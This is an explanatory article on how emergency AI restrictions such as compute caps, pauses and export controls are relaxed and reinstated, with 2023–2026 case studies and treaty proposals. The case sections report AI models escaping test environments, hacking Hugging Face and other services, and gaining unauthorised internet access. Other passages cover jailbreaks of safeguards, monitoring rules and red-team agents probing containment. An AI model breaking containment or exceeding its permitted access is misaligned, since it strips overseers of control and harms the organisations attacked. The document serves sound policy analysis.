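# Staged and reversible wind-down of emergency AI safety measures

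## What are emergency AI safety measures, and what is a staged, reversible wind-down?

An emergency AI safety measure is a restriction on the development, access or use of artificial intelligence that a government or an AI company imposes in response to an acute danger and intends to lift later. In 2026, for example, the US government restricted models from the developer Anthropic. Companies have also paused their own training runs, and researchers have drafted far broader measures, up to a worldwide halt on the most advanced systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a halt that could last for decades but is meant to end once developers can safely build superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

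The wind-down of a measure is the process of relaxing and ending it. In a staged wind-down, the restrictions loosen one step at a time, with a decision before each step. A wind-down is reversible if the authority in charge can restore a restriction after loosening it. Writers on AI policy have focused mostly on how to impose limits, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the mechanism for weakening or ending them has received little attention.

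### What the measures restrict

A developer trains a model by running a learning procedure on thousands of specialised chips. The procedure sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Running the finished model is called inference. Some emergency measures apply to training and others to inference, which considerably affects how easily a government can enforce them.

A compute cap limits how much computation can go into training one model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the prohibition would block new training runs of a size that developers have already completed. In the full 2025 text of the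 proposal, Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but operations are easier to define and measure.

A pause stops the training of new models or a company's internal use of a model. A compute cap does less, because developers can still improve their models through better data and algorithms. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would therefore fit under a cap of 10²⁴ in a little over four years at the low end of that range, or a little over one year at the high end. For this reason, drafters of long-lasting caps add research limits, which prohibit work that would make general-purpose models more capable or help developers evade the cap. Barnett thinks governments would need some such limits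 to restrain AI for more than a few months.

Bans and licences on access regulate inference by determining who may run or query an existing model. They are manageable to enforce while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Enforcement becomes much harder once copies circulate, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few.

Compulsory monitoring requires the owners of chips to declare them and to let inspectors check what the chips are doing. It restricts little by itself, but without it, a cap depends on trusting the people it applies to. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) outside monitored facilities. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

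### A compute cap raised in steps

Suppose a group of states caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP and plans to raise the cap to 10²⁵, then to 10²⁶, and then to remove it. Each period in which the cap stays at one level is a *stage*. A *relaxation condition* is what must be true before the cap rises by one step. The states might require that inspectors have located nearly all of the world's large chip clusters, and that outside testers have failed to get the strongest permitted models to help with a biological weapon. A *termination condition* is what must be true before the cap is removed. Both terms are Finke's, and he treats termination as a special case of relaxation, since a high enough cap has the same effect as none.

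Suppose that during the second stage inspectors find an undeclared data centre. The discovery is a *trigger*, an event or measured value that starts a review or a return to tighter rules. If the states then lower the cap to 10²⁴ again, that is *reinstatement*. They can do this quickly only if they still have the inspectors, the legal authority to give the order and an up-to-date register of chips. The staff, legal powers, data and equipment they keep ready for this are their *standby capacity*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar idea, a "Compute Pause Button", which is a technical and legal apparatus that could prevent training runs above a critical threshold.

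In the example, reinstating a lower cap restricts only future training runs, so a model lawfully trained at 10²⁵ FLOP in the second stage still exists after the cap is lowered again. A cap fixed in FLOP also allows more capable models each year, even if nobody decides to relax it. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their upper threshold to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect than models trained with the same compute are today. To deal with this, their proposal lets the parties change the thresholds after the agreement has started.

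The cap might also carry a *sunset clause*, a provision that ends it on a set date, say after five years, unless the states renew it. People often confuse such a date with a condition for ending the measure, and both with a power to bring the measure back. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called for a pause defined by its length, at least six months. The campaign group PauseAI expressly rejects that approach. In its *mitigating pause failures*, development resumes when it becomes possible to build provably safe AI. Scher and colleagues start from a statement, signed by tens of thousands of people in late 2025, that also sets a condition. Under it, nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe and kept under control, and the public firmly supports developing it. Barnett addresses the power to bring a measure back, asking whether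 governments would still be able to restrict further development if they came to see it as an unacceptable risk.

A measure can have any one of these without the others. A cap with only an end date lapses on schedule even if the danger has grown. A cap with only a condition may outlast its purpose because nobody will certify that the condition holds, or because the parties disagree about whether it does. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball on this last difficulty. He asks what metric a US–China agreement would have to satisfy, who would decide, and what would happen if one side thought the metric was satisfied and the other did not. A power to reinstate the cap doesn't settle these questions, but it reduces the harm from a wrong answer, provided that the standby capacity behind it actually exists.

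### Lifting too early and lifting too late

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has a model that makes the first error fairly precise. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes the monthly hazard of a catastrophe as

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · v] · e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the most advanced AI, v is the speed at which F is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use at all. The term k(F) · v is the danger of moving to stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause sets v to zero, which removes the second danger. The first remains, and shrinks as safety research adds to S. In Gan's calibration a year of ordinary safety research multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by about 0.36. A government that lifts the pause a year too early forgoes that reduction, and the hazard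 at each later level is then nearly three times what it could have been.

Gan presents his numbers as a scenario, not as estimates, and the factor of 0.36 depends heavily on judgments he takes from elsewhere. The structure of his equation is more useful than the figure. In it, the benefit of a pause comes from the knowledge gained, so a pause in which nobody does safety research achieves very little. The equation leaves out how hard some mistakes are to reverse. Barnett points out that the weights of the leading open models take up only about one terabyte, and that no state could easily prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

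Lifting emergency measures too late first harms the people who would have benefited from more advanced AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and finds in his models that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Yudkowsky and Soares, two prominent advocates of a halt, hold that if anyone builds such a system, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Import AI, 2026). He analyzes the question from the standpoint of people who exist now. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent has reason to wait longer.

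Two further problems make waiting to lift a cap less safe than it looks. Without them, caution would favour waiting, since a cap held too long can still be lifted next month.

Overhang is capability that developers could reach quickly once a restriction ends, because chips or methods improved while it was in force. The example most writers discuss comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the project recommends, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and so delay superintelligence to 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates the overhang that would build up in the meantime. In the scenario, software progress stops around 2030, while the world's stock of AI compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion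 (a feedback loop in which AI systems rapidly improve AI) about five times as fast. An intelligence explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast by 2033 and about 600 times as fast by 2040. A process that would have taken a year could then take weeks, or as little as a day.

The agreement may also collapse before anyone lifts it. Gan considers a pause between two rival countries in which installed compute continues to grow. The longer the pause lasts, the less time a cheating country needs to reach the frozen frontier, and the less time the other has to respond. In his example, the weaker country needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause and 5.74 months two years later. Once that time falls below 6.89 months, which happens after 18.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth to the parties. If monitoring costs half as much, this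 happens after 31.8 months. If it costs twice as much, the pause never holds. Plan A includes a full pause of five years, from 2035 to 2040. Gan assumes the payoffs, so the exact months deserve little weight, but the direction of the effect follows from growing compute alone.

### Must the exit come before the restriction?

David Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal's Mila laboratory and founding CEO of Evitable, a nonprofit focused on AI risks, argues for stopping first and deciding what follows later. He compares this to a house fire. The occupants put the fire out before they discuss whether to go on living there. Afterwards they check that nothing is smouldering, assess the damage (including any they caused while fighting the fire), work out how it started, and only then decide whether to light the stove again. Krueger's best reason is political, since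 many people who would never agree on what role AI should have in society could still agree to stop, and arguing about that role could prevent that agreement. He also wants the public to have a say in what follows, and thinks people will need time to learn enough about AI to take part.

Other considerations support him. The essay *Stop AI Now* observes that Washington would first have to decide, then bring in Beijing, then the rest of the world. It expects this to take a long time, which is a reason not to lengthen the agenda. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* adds that nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous. Finke favours early exit terms but concedes that companies with money at stake will work to satisfy the wording of a condition whether or not the danger has fallen.

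Those who want the exit settled first reply that states will not sign without it. Finke argues that a government's view of the risks and benefits of AI may change quickly, so it will want a plausible way out and is more likely to cheat if it signs without one. Krueger agrees in principle that the exit should come first if uncertainty about the aftermath is what prevents the pause. The disagreement on this point is an empirical one about how governments would behave in a negotiation, and Ball's questions suggest that at least some policy people would hold out for answers.

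A stronger reply is that states *should* not sign without exit terms, even if they would. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that treaties do not last forever, citing the START agreements on nuclear arms, which fell apart after thirty years. If a halt on AI also falls apart, the race begins again, so it is better for development to resume sooner under good conditions than later in a scramble. On this view, every halt eventually ends, and the drafters can choose only whether to plan for that. Scott Alexander makes a broader demand in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, urging readers to ask whether the author of any AI policy has a vision of where it all ends up.

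Forethought's post shows where Krueger's analogy fails. If the world halts software but keeps building chips, the danger grows during the pause, whereas a burnt kitchen doesn't become more flammable while the family thinks things over. The post also argues that freezing chip production first is easier to reverse, because states can add chips later. States that start by building chips would have to destroy enormously valuable data centres and factories to change course. But freezing hardware also has drawbacks, such as making it easier for software advances to leak to secret projects, and Forethought is unsure which approach is safer. Either way, when drafters choose what to freeze at the start, they also shape how the measures can be wound down later, even if they don't discuss it.

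So Krueger is partly right about the exit. The technical conditions for relaxing a measure can be written later, because the people who eventually apply them will know more than anyone does now. But a treaty meant to last for years must settle at the outset what the measure freezes, who will judge the conditions and who keeps the power to reinstate it. A single government that must restrict access to one dangerous model within days can act first and write its conditions in the following weeks, before much overhang builds up.

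## How have emergency restrictions on AI been lifted so far?

The clearest case so far comes from the United States, where the government restricted two AI models in June 2026, three days after their release. It worked out the terms of their return afterwards and lifted the restriction in two steps within 18 days. AI developers have also paused some of their own training and testing, and a few national regulators have blocked a chatbot and then allowed it again. All of these measures were much smaller and shorter than a worldwide compute cap, so they offer little evidence about how to unwind a restriction that has lasted for years. They do show who decides to relax a restriction, on what grounds, and what remains in place afterwards.

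### The US export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the emergency restrictions were triggered by a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

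After learning of the report, the government issued an "is-informed letter" on 12 June, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), nobody had applied export controls to AI models in this way before. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model, or giving any foreign person access to it, including foreign nationals on its staff.

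The order restricting foreigners' access took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. This limited the options for relaxing the restriction. The government could hardly start by readmitting users from allied countries if Anthropic couldn't identify them. It started with a list of named organisations.

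That first step came on 26 June, in a letter from Lutnick to Anthropic's chief compute officer, which Fortune (2026) described from a copy seen by Bloomberg News. Under the letter, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex. The grounds, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), were that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" (the chance that a controlled item ends up with someone who should not have it) and that Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place.

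Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5. The government knew who would be using Mythos 5, but it could not know this about Fable 5. When only a short list of cybersecurity organisations has access, vetting them can provide much of the protection that filtering requests provides when a model is open to the public.

The second step ended the measure on 30 June, when Lutnick announced on X that the controls in the June 12 letter "are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and that neither model needed a licence any longer. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide from 1 July. Mythos 5 was available again only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other domestic and international partners. This remaining limit no longer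 rested on a legal control but on an understanding between the company and the government, which outsiders can't easily inspect.

Anthropic trained a new classifier between the order and its withdrawal. The classifier is a smaller AI system that watches an interaction and blocks harmful requests. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

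Anthropic also ran the same tests on weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the report revealed little danger specific to Fable 5, and the government ended the measure because Anthropic had addressed one technique, without evidence that the overall danger had fallen. Anthropic made the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in this result.

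### What Anthropic agreed to

The 26 June letter mentions a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models but, as Axios notes, does not elaborate. The letter accompanying the final withdrawal was somewhat more specific. According to DW, which relied on a copy seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

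Anthropic's own post has the fullest version of its commitments. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the company will give government partners early access to test the model and its safeguards before a broad release. It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing safeguards) and share the fixes for independent testing. It will set up teams for joint research and supply "a significant compute allocation" of unstated size, and it will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. Anthropic says that these commitments partly restate existing cooperation.

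The promises are all about procedure. None requires Anthropic to hold back a model if government testers object, or to take one down within a set time when a serious jailbreak appears. Such a promise would have put some of the power to reinstate the restriction into the agreement itself. The Commerce Department still holds that power, as it did in June. The withdrawal ended a licence requirement but left the underlying export law unchanged, so the department can send another letter at any time. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that the controls could return.

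OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. At the government's request, it first gave its model GPT-5.6 Sol a limited release, then launched it publicly on 9 July, nine days after the export control on Anthropic ended. A request is quicker to make and easier to drop than an order, but it is also harder to challenge because it gives a court or congressional committee no legal instrument to examine.

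### The pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, along with four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the measures that followed, and OpenAI's own posts give the detail. The company imposed several overlapping restrictions and relaxed them at different speeds.

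OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first restriction. Immediately after the incident, the company stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time. Some resumed, while others needed further changes.

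The second restriction had a different trigger, which OpenAI had defined in advance. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets capability levels for dangerous skills. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

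On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the third restriction, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer and restarted on 28 August.

OpenAI's conditions for resuming ordinary workloads were more concrete than those for its largest run. For ordinary workloads, for instance, model-written code had to run in stronger isolation, and the network had to be arranged so that one compromised service could not by itself open a path to the internet. Engineers can check both requirements. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. For the largest run, the company wanted to validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but it published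 no measure of how much evidence would be enough. CEO Sam Altman was similarly inexact about the reason for pausing. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act "if we felt" that capabilities were outrunning safety.

OpenAI published one precise rule for stopping again, the most specific in any of these cases. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule applies to a single run, and OpenAI employees apply it. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored.

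The August measures slowed Astra more than they slowed OpenAI. In the week after the company restricted the model, the share of its chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by about 59%, while the allocation to other classes rose by about 17% and offset most of the drop, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company shifted resources towards safety. Both can be true, since the figures are broken down by class of model and not by what the chips were used for. A developer that can move its chips to other work loses less by pausing one model, so the pause is easier to sustain but slows the field less.

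OpenAI gave no date for returning to its normal pace. Its head of safety, Mia Glaese, said in August that things were very far from back to normal, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*.

### The September pause and the return to training

On 20 September containment failed again, and a model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and running its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later. Some reports give the wrong date for the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, but OpenAI's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives 20 September.

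This was the only true reinstatement among the cases covered here. OpenAI had loosened its restrictions in August, but little more than three weeks after the largest run restarted, it had to reimpose a broad pause. The August security work was either inadequate or unfinished. The company could act quickly because it controls its computers and needed nobody's consent. A group of states trying to reverse an increase in a compute cap would have neither advantage.

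Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents attack its research environments. The agents found weaknesses, including some that let them reach the live internet, and the company fixed them. In the statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said only that its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without being caught by its monitoring. There could still be routes that are difficult or that the monitors would catch. This may well be a sensible standard, since no one can prove that a complex system has no holes. But OpenAI described it on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed, so nobody outside the company could have objected to it before OpenAI applied it.

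Outside checks on the repairs were also limited. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Their review also doesn't cover the system as it stood at the October restart. It ran from 21 July to 11 August and assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

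OpenAI ended its training pause after 11 days and replaced it with a narrower restriction that has no end date and no published condition for lifting it. Its frontier models now train on stored copies of web pages, with no access to the live internet. The restriction will stay until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain what those improvements would look like. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the block will last until OpenAI "feels it has adequate safeguards".

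OpenAI has since made the staging more formal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's progress into research, use by employees, and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. OpenAI says it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra under this approach. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company has also built a central control that can stop the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that four independent evaluators will examine its models and safeguards. OpenAI still decides whether to advance a model.

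### Anthropic's partial pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause training powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them. In mid-August, days before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic said that no pause on its most capable models would be required if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

After its models broke into outside organisations' systems during testing, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Some of them stayed paused when the rest resumed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* reports that in October Anthropic also began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet, two weeks before OpenAI announced its own ban. The two companies' actions were therefore more alike than their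 statements. Each stopped the activities it judged most dangerous and restarted them in stages, deciding for itself when each stage was ready.

### National blocks on ChatGPT and Grok

The oldest case had the clearest conditions for lifting the restriction. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited a leak of users' conversations and payment details, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, and the absence of any age check. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in response.

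On 11 April the Garante published a list of what OpenAI had to do to have the order suspended, most of it by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain to users and non-users how it used data, let people object to the use of their data for training, offer ways to correct or erase false information about them, and ask users their age. It restored the service on 28 April, with other requirements still to meet. It had to begin a public information campaign by 15 May, submit a plan for an age-verification system by the end of May, and have the system working by the end of September. The Garante also kept its investigation open.

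This comes close to the staged wind-down described in the previous section. A public authority set written conditions, with dates, for lifting the restrictions. It let the product back when the company had met the urgent ones and kept the slower ones in force under threat of further action. The Garante wrote these conditions 12 days after it first acted, which supports the view that a single government facing a narrow problem need not decide in advance how to lift its restrictions. Its task was easier than the Commerce Department's, though, because anyone can see whether a website has a privacy notice or an age gate, while it takes judgement to say whether a safeguard will withstand the next jailbreak, and the answer may change within a week.

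The blocks on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, were lifted on looser terms. In January 2026 Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked it because users were producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. Malaysia's communications regulator restored access on 23 January, after the platform X, where Grok operates, had introduced additional safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February, on the basis of written commitments from X. It described the return as conditional and warned that it would block Grok again if it found further violations. Indonesia set the more useful precedent because it stated publicly what would bring the block back, although it did not specify how serious a violation would have to be.

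### The cases compared

| Measure and who decided | Trigger | Condition for lifting | Dates | What stayed in force | How it could return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (US Commerce Department) | Report of a way round Fable 5's safeguards | "Appropriate safeguards"; no published threshold | Imposed 12 June 2026, eased 26 June, ended 30 June | Limited access to Mythos 5; Anthropic's commitments | Another letter from the department |
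| Limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, at the US government's request) | Government request | No published threshold | Public launch 9 July 2026 | No formal restriction | Another request |
| Pauses of July and August (OpenAI) | Hugging Face incident; possible Critical rating for Astra | Security standard for each workload; more evidence of alignment for the largest run | From July 2026; largest run restarted 28 August | Stricter isolation and monitoring | Staff stop a run if they cannot clear an alert in 30 minutes |
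| Pause of September (OpenAI) | Containment failure | OpenAI's confidence in its added safeguards | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | No live internet access in frontier training | Central stop control; review before each stage |
| Paused cyber evaluations and training environments (Anthropic) | Unauthorised actions by its models in testing | Anthropic's own judgement | Several weeks in summer 2026 | Some environments still paused | Anthropic's own decision |
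| Order against ChatGPT (Italian data protection authority) | Data leak, no legal basis, no age check | Published list with deadlines | 30 March to 28 April 2023 | Later deadlines; open investigation | A new order |
| Block on Grok (Malaysian regulator) | Sexualised images of real people | Additional safeguards by X | 11 to 23 January 2026 | Monitoring by the regulator | A new block |
| Block on Grok (Indonesian government) | The same | Written commitments by X | 10 January to 1 February 2026 | Conditional access | A new block after further violations |

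### Did the US government need a published threshold?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and Dean Ball made similar criticisms of the American case, noting that officials lifted the control at their own discretion and could reimpose it the same way, with no published threshold for either decision. Members of Congress had raised doubts while the control was in force. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, called the action a significant new application of export law and warned that it raised important questions for other AI developers.

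The government has answered the criticism partly on legal grounds. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not require one. He may be right about the law, but his answer also confirms much of the criticism, because it means that one department could get a publicly released model withdrawn without having to persuade any other part of the government.

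Both of Lutnick's decisions refer to an evaluation of diversion risks, so it would be unfair to call the lifting arbitrary. But this criterion comes from a body of law designed mainly for goods and technical data, where the worry is that a buyer will pass an item on. It fits the first step well, since the department could ask whether each organisation in the annex would keep Mythos 5 to itself. The criterion is poorly suited to the second step, when almost anyone in the world could use Fable 5 from 1 July and the main concern was whether its safeguards would hold. The department never published the level of protection it considered sufficient. The only available figure, the block rate of over 99%, comes from Anthropic and covers a single technique.

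The best defence of the government is that it had no threshold to publish. Anthropic concedes that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. A threshold invented in the three days between the release and the order would probably have been a bad one. This excuses how the control began but is a weaker excuse for how it ended, because by 30 June the department had test results from its own researchers and could at least have published what they had tested and what result had satisfied it.

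The omission matters most for reinstatement. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks in its models, most of them minor, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. The control could come back every few weeks if any bypass triggered it, and limiting the trigger to serious bypasses would require someone to define "serious". Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do, how many different offensive tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By the company's account of the Amazon report, the jailbreak described there would score low on at least the first two, and a government using such a scale might never have imposed the June control. That may be a point in the scale's favour, but it also makes it important who writes the scale. Anthropic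 is currently drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, several of which develop the models it would apply to.

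## What do proposed agreements to limit AI say about relaxing the limits?

In June 2026 a single cabinet secretary decided when the American restriction would end. States that agree on a common cap have no single official who can make that decision, so they need either a rule for raising the cap or a procedure for writing one. Finke, who addresses this problem most directly, assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed a compute cap, that some states outside the agreement could still build up their own computing capacity, and that no party can switch off another's chips. Under these assumptions, a government that breaks the agreement risks little except its reputation.

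### Four tests and seven kinds of condition

Finke judges a relaxation condition by four properties. It is *accurate* if it holds only when the danger has fallen, even though some companies will try to meet it early and some opponents of AI will try to stop anyone from ever meeting it. It is *verifiable* if all the parties can confirm that it holds with evidence they all trust. It *preserves sovereignty* if a government that changes its mind about AI still has a plausible way out. It has *precedent* if states have successfully used something similar.

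These properties often conflict. For example, governments most need to know whether the world is ready for stronger AI, but that is very hard to establish beyond dispute. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less frightened governments would care more about freedom of action and conditions they can easily check. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt, so a real negotiation may well produce cruder conditions than Finke's ranking suggests.

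He then grades seven kinds of condition:

| Kind of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
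| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

An agreement with no condition can still end. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can terminate any treaty if all of them consent, and a state may sometimes leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks this could apply if an outside state gained a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. (His text rates the precedent for this option as low, although his table has it as medium.)

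Of the conditions for lifting a cap, a fixed time limit is the easiest to verify but among the least accurate. Developers who expect the cap to lapse can also use its last months to prepare to train as soon as it ends.

The grade for incidents looks generous. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, so a condition requiring no incidents would probably never be met. The parties would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to count, and on whether to blame the AI or the person using it. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident on purpose. More fundamentally, a period without incidents under the cap is weak evidence about what would happen without it.

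Making relaxation of the cap depend on a single global AI project mostly moves the decision to that project, which would still have to determine when to build stronger AI. If the condition requires a particular state to join, that state can keep the cap in force by staying out.

Of the kinds of progress he considers, Finke grades only preparedness high for accuracy. It covers safety research and society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and job losses. The signatories could appoint a council of experts and raise the cap only with its approval, but they would have to decide what to ask it. They could ask how likely human extinction is over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. As printed, Finke's version of this clause would end the agreement if catastrophe were substantially *less* likely with the agreement in place, which must be the reverse of what he intends.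 Even with the wording corrected, a government might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the experts, or be more cautious than they are.

The council could instead judge narrower technical questions, such as whether a model resists jailbreaks. Finke describes tests in which recruited testers spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking a safeguard, and none of them got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the states had tied an increase in the cap to the first test, they would have raised it because of a safeguard that failed within a week of public testing. Such a condition should at least require the safeguard to withstand public attacks for some months.

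### What if the parties agree on nothing?

Finke recommends a cap that lasts five years, but does not choose among the technical conditions for relaxing it. During those years, the signatories set up an organisation to propose conditions, which must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. The parties must accept the conditions. If they cannot agree on them by the end of the five years, they may agree to extend the cap for two more years or terminate it. A state may also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

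Finke's proposal is modeled on the treaty system that protects the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its parties to research without binding them to cut emissions, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Finke reverses the order, so that the restrictions come first and the parties settle later how to relax them. The advantage is that by then they will have seen how safety research fares under the cap. But reversing the order also changes who gains from delay. Governments became subject to the ozone limits only after agreeing to the protocol, whereas a government that dislikes a temporary cap can let it expire by refusing to agree on what follows.

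Suppose that in the fifth year one major signatory has come to believe it would win a race to more powerful AI. It could reject every proposed condition and then decline the extension. Since an extension needs agreement, the cap would end, and the next day the country could train a model of any size. It would not have broken a promise, so it would avoid the damage to its reputation that the whole arrangement depends on as a deterrent. Letting the cap expire would be easier than using the withdrawal clause, which requires a government to give notice and a reason.

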